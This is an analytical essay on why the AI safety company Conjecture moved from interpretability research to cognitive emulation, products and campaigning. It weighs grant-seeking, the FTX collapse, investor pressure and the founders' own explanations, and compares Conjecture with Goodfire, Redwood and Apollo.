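| The search for grants slowed and bent the research | Work shaped to please donors, and faster progress once the search eased | Supported for the delay; possible as an indirect cause of the change |
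| The fall of FTX cut off money | Plans that changed only after 11 November 2022, along with cuts | Unsupported as the trigger; possible as a push towards investors |
| The founders thought time was short and their research had failed | A bad verdict before the new programme, and similar changes in groups with other funding | Supported |
| Independence from Open Philanthropy left the founders free to campaign | Restraint while they were courting donors, and open criticism afterwards | Possible |

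### The search for grants

Conjecture had private investors from the start, but in 2022 it looked to donors for much of the money it needed to grow. In an interview that July, Leahy said the company was already short of funds. He said that about one in three applications in its first hiring round had been very good, and that he had projects and managers for the people he wanted to hire but not enough money to pay them.

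He wanted so many people because he did not know which approach to alignment would work, and he compared his strategy to rolling many dice when you need a high number. If each of ten unrelated projects has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. A group that can afford only one project has a 5 percent chance, unless concentrating on it improves the odds.

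The founders went to California to look for this money. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that the team spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, meeting researchers and grantmakers. Three or four staff regularly worked at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace, and about 11 were there on the busiest day. Conjecture also held a party for a couple of hundred people, mostly safety researchers, after an effective altruism conference. The critics reported that when prominent effective altruism donors gave money, they gave much less than the company had first requested.

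Conjecture wrote in its November 2022 retrospective that seeking grants had taken up senior staff's time and led it to spend a few months "over-optimizing our research to be legible to funders". Research is legible if an outsider can quickly see what it claims and why it matters. A grantmaker can judge a polished paper more easily than a rough experiment that fails in two days, even though the experiment may teach researchers a great deal and they may learn nothing new in the last two months of writing the paper.

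The dates fit this account. The polytope paper, which the founders thought they had polished for too long, came out in late September 2022, a month after their discussions with the FTX Future Fund. According to the retrospective, the interpretability team made faster progress over the next two months. The founders had switched to short research cycles by then, which alone may explain the faster progress. But they switched partly because they regretted spending so long polishing the paper.

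No donor is known to have asked for the polish, and the founders seem to have guessed wrongly about what donors wanted. Ben Pace, whose Bay Area offices the team had visited, recalled in a comment on the retrospective that he had mainly advised them to publish their ideas so that others could evaluate them. Rough notes would have been enough for that. Conjecture admitted that it had "miscalculated" how much polish would help it raise money, and that it had also been afraid of embarrassing itself. The critics found many of its posts difficult to understand.

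Funding still affected the research, without anyone needing to give an order, and the influence came from people who had given the company little. A group may pay more attention to a funder whose money it hopes to get than to one who has already paid, especially if the latter has accepted a minority of the votes. That gave donors more influence over Conjecture's daily work in 2022 than its shareholders had.

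Funding mainly influenced how the researchers worked. Interpretability had been on Conjecture's agenda since the launch, so the search for grants did not introduce it, but it may have kept it there longer, since Open Philanthropy had recently invited proposals on the subject. Leahy later dated the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer 2022, when the company was still talking to donors. Conjecture published them only after it had decided to rely more on venture capital, but the founders may have needed those months to develop the idea, and there is no sign that they held it back to please anyone.

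More simply, the delay could have contributed to the change by taking up research time. The founders judged their research after only eight months, and a few lost months are a large part of that. If the team had spent less time on presentation, it might have had its sparse autoencoder result before the founders' verdict instead of a month after it. That probably wouldn't have saved the programme, because the result didn't change the founders' minds when it arrived.

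Looking for grants also affected Conjecture's reputation. In its reply to the critics, the company described its August 2022 discussions with the Future Fund as a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had faced. It complained that these discussions had still left the field's Bay Area leaders thinking it was secretive. Donors and researchers in a small field know one another, so a group that shows its plans to one donor may also be judged by others in the field.

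### What did the fall of FTX change?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Conjecture published its retrospective 12 days later. Sam Bankman-Fried was an investor in Conjecture, and his Future Fund was a possible donor. No public record shows how much he had invested or whether the fund had promised a grant.

FTX's collapse came too late to have started most of the changes the retrospective describes. Conjecture wrote that money for alignment was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", evidently meaning the collapse, and Leahy's complaint in July supports this. Conjecture also already had a product team with early demos, which it could hardly have put together in the 12 days since the collapse. It was still hiring for more than nine positions, with a deadline of 16 December, when a company whose money had suddenly disappeared would normally have stopped.

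Its later finances support the same conclusion. If the listing of a $10 million investment round in October 2022 is correct, Conjecture had new money just before the collapse. Even if it is wrong, the company's accounts imply that it had about £7.7 million in cash at the end of 2023.

FTX's collapse probably made it harder for Conjecture to go back to donors. FTX's Future Fund had been an unusually good prospect for a company like Conjecture. Leahy had pointed out in July that the fund advised many nonprofits to become for-profit companies if they could. After the collapse, groups that had lost promised grants, including Redwood, turned to the remaining donors. The founders' regret at not approaching venture investors earlier would have seemed more urgent in those weeks. The collapse may have strengthened their decision to build products and narrow their research, but the evidence does not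 suggest that it gave them the idea.

### Did investors want revenue?

The founders had always intended to sell something. At the launch, Conjecture said it was not committed to any product and had the independence to spend significant time on infrastructure and research first. Starting a product team some months later fit this plan, so it isn't evidence that shareholders had lost patience.

The timing also doesn't fit investor pressure. Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation less than eleven months after its public launch, and start-up investors usually expect to wait years for a return. The founders controlled the board and most of the votes. An investor could still have threatened to stay out of the next funding round, but nobody has reported such a threat.

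Conjecture had a product arm, Lemma Labs, three months before it proposed cognitive emulation. If investors wanted revenue, this separate team and brand could pursue it without any change to the company's research. Lemma's first product, a transcription service, had no obvious connection with the new programme. Conjecture first presented cognitive emulation to alignment researchers as a slow and partly secret safety proposal, which was unlikely to impress investors who wanted sales.

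A better version of the argument is that cognitive emulation may have been more attractive to the founders from the beginning because they expected it to be easier to sell. They had just decided to raise more venture capital and knew they would need something to tell investors. A system that carries out office tasks reliably is easier to sell than a theory of polytopes, and a year later the company was offering businesses such a system. The founders themselves said that the same kind of anticipation had led them to polish research for donors, but no comparable statement exists about investors.

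Pace worried that publishing products might be "the beginning of the end", because the company might need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable and would neglect alignment in the meantime. He also didn't want an alignment group to prove how profitable AI could be. If Conjecture had to sell something, he preferred a product for a small market that would not attract dozens of competitors.

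His estimate shows a weakness in the plan. Three years from November 2022 would have ended in November 2025, but at its 2024 rate of spending Conjecture would have run out of cash in summer 2025. The company needed to become profitable faster than Pace thought likely, or find more money.

Commercial pressure is easiest to see at this late stage. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his public statements, reports that Conjecture changed its product in 2025 and presents this as an example of limited funding and commercial competition redirecting safety research. It cites Leahy's March 2026 retrospective, but the interpretation may be the summary's rather than his. The account fits the company's shrinking cash, but it does not show that shareholders demanded the change, since any organisation running out of money has to do something. A nonprofit would have had to please donors instead of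 customers or new investors.

Commercial supporters can also influence a group without owning a share of it. The critics gave the example of EleutherAI, which received computing power from the company CoreWeave. CoreWeave then used EleutherAI's models to sell a service called GooseAI. The critics guessed that wanting to please such sponsors and keep growing had limited EleutherAI's work on safety. They had no direct evidence, but the case suggests that turning down investment would not have freed the founders from businesses with other priorities.

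### The founders' own explanation

The founders said they changed direction because they expected powerful AI soon and their research was not making enough progress. Their expectation about AI predated the company's launch. In July 2022 Leahy said that even a 30 percent chance of AGI within five years was enough to determine what the company should do. Since that expectation hardly changed, it cannot explain why they changed direction in February 2023 and not earlier. Their opinion of their research did change, and they published their new opinion three months before the new programme.

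This admission is more credible because it worked against Conjecture's efforts to hire staff and raise money. It also has some independent support from Redwood, which lost faith in its own interpretability work at almost the same time, despite having ample grants and no shareholders. Disappointing research could therefore have led Conjecture to change direction without any influence from investors.

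The founders' belief in short timelines explains why they left their earlier work better than it explains what they chose next. Someone who expects AGI within five years has equally good reason to run many quick experiments, give up research for politics, or bet everything on one ambitious design. Because the explanation would fit any of these choices, it is hard to test and should get less credit for fitting the one they made.

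Limited funding helps explain why Conjecture chose only one programme. The retrospective says that the founders still believed in a larger portfolio of bets, but had decided to focus on "a unifying agenda for the time being" because funding was limited. Four months earlier, Leahy had talked about making many bets. The retrospective is the company's most direct statement that its finances changed its research plans, but it refers to the amount of money available. The founders did not say that investors had asked for a narrower programme.

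Despite the shortage of money, Conjecture could have afforded to continue its old research for a while, though it would have run out sooner. About eight people had worked on the company's public research. Conjecture spent roughly £240,000 per person in 2024. At that rate, keeping all eight for another year would have cost £1.9 million, a quarter of the cash the company had left at the end of 2023.

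Conjecture spent part of its money on products instead. The critics estimated that nearly as many people were working on products in June 2023 as had worked on the public research. Both teams were paid from the same limited funds, though they may have needed different skills. The founders' decision to become a product company therefore reduced what they could spend on research, even if no shareholder ever mentioned interpretability. They could defend the decision as an investment in future income.

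### Why campaigning is different

Conjecture's shareholders have no evident way to profit from a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, is a nonprofit, so it has no shares that could rise in value if the campaign succeeds. Investors seeking a profit would probably not have pushed Conjecture towards campaigning for a ban.

Conjecture might have had a commercial motive for the campaign, but it never had a general system to sell, and it closed while the campaign was growing. If governments outlawed opaque AI systems above a certain level of ability, a company that could set bounds on its system's abilities might have the market to itself. Cognitive emulation was also slow to develop, so its owners would have gained from anything that held back faster competitors. Some of Conjecture's backers, however, had interests that conflicted with the campaign. Nat Friedman,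 for example, invested in Conjecture but also sponsored EleutherAI's open models.

Equity funding made the campaign easier. The founders controlled the company, so shareholders could not order Leahy back to product work, and the company could pay its staff while they talked to officials. In February 2024 Leahy listed advising politicians among Conjecture's activities, alongside research and building language models. A grant restricted to one research project would not have covered advising politicians. A general grant might have, although charities face limits on lobbying.

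The other possible benefit was independence from the field's main donors. Pace's comment from November 2022 is relevant because it describes the founders just after their search for grants. He thought their efforts at coordination had been misguided, because they seemed to want everyone to be friends and nobody to feel criticised. He warned them not to trade away their ability to say what was going on. Neel Nanda disagreed with the general principle, arguing that complete frankness can destroy useful cooperation.

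Within a year the founders were speaking very frankly. In its June 2023 reply to the critics, Conjecture attacked effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that disagreements over strategy had turned into attacks on its reputation. In October Leahy and Alfour publicly demanded that Open Philanthropy call for a halt. As the independence explanation predicts, the founders went from conciliatory to confrontational once they relied on investors rather than donors.

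Other things had changed too. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and public calls for a pause began that month. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since donors may have been reluctant to fund Conjecture partly because of its founders' views. The break with Open Philanthropy was also incomplete. In April 2023, a month after Leahy signed the letter calling for a pause, it recommended funding for a training programme at Conjecture, so his signature evidently did not make the company unacceptable as a host.

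The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has also called for a halt, so such a campaign did not require independence from grants either. Private money probably made it less risky for Conjecture's founders to attack the largest donor in their field, but they might have done it anyway.

### Goodfire kept investors and interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, shows that investors will pay for interpretability. It sells tools for examining and changing what happens inside AI models. It announced a first round of $7 million in August 2024, then $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic taking part, and $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire was still an interpretability company at its third round, about a year and a half after the first, whereas Conjecture had changed direction in less than a year with far less money.

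Conjecture's own launch announcement listed "interpretability tools or services" among the products it might sell. If its investors had only wanted revenue, it could have tried to sell the research it was already doing. Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's investor-funded work on sparse autoencoders, later did interpretability research at Apollo, funded largely by grants, and then at Goodfire, again with investors' money.

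But the two companies started in different conditions. In 2022 sparse autoencoders had barely worked on a real language model. By the time Goodfire was looking for its first investors, Anthropic had used them to find features in a commercial model, so there was something to show a customer. Goodfire's investors also chose a company whose whole business was interpretability, whereas Conjecture's investors had backed founders with several research programmes and no particular product. Goodfire's success shows that equity investment can support interpretability work in good conditions, but not what Conjecture's investors would have tolerated in 2023.

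Taking investors' money does not always drive a group out of interpretability, since Conjecture and Goodfire both had investors and only Conjecture left. Grants do not always keep a group in the field either, since Redwood and Apollo both depended on them and still left.

The same cases provide almost no evidence about whether one kind of funding makes leaving more likely. Three of the four groups left, and if funding made no difference, the one that stayed would have been an investor-funded group half the time. Even a perfect split, with both investor-funded groups leaving and both grant-funded groups staying, would happen by chance one time in six. The groups also differed in size, location and leadership, and were chosen for comparison because their histories were interesting.

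Documents from inside Conjecture would be more useful than comparisons with a few more organisations. In 2023 the company offered to publish its discussions with the Future Fund if the other participants agreed. Reading those discussions alongside its pitches to investors would show whether it described the same research differently to each group, and whether either asked it to change course.
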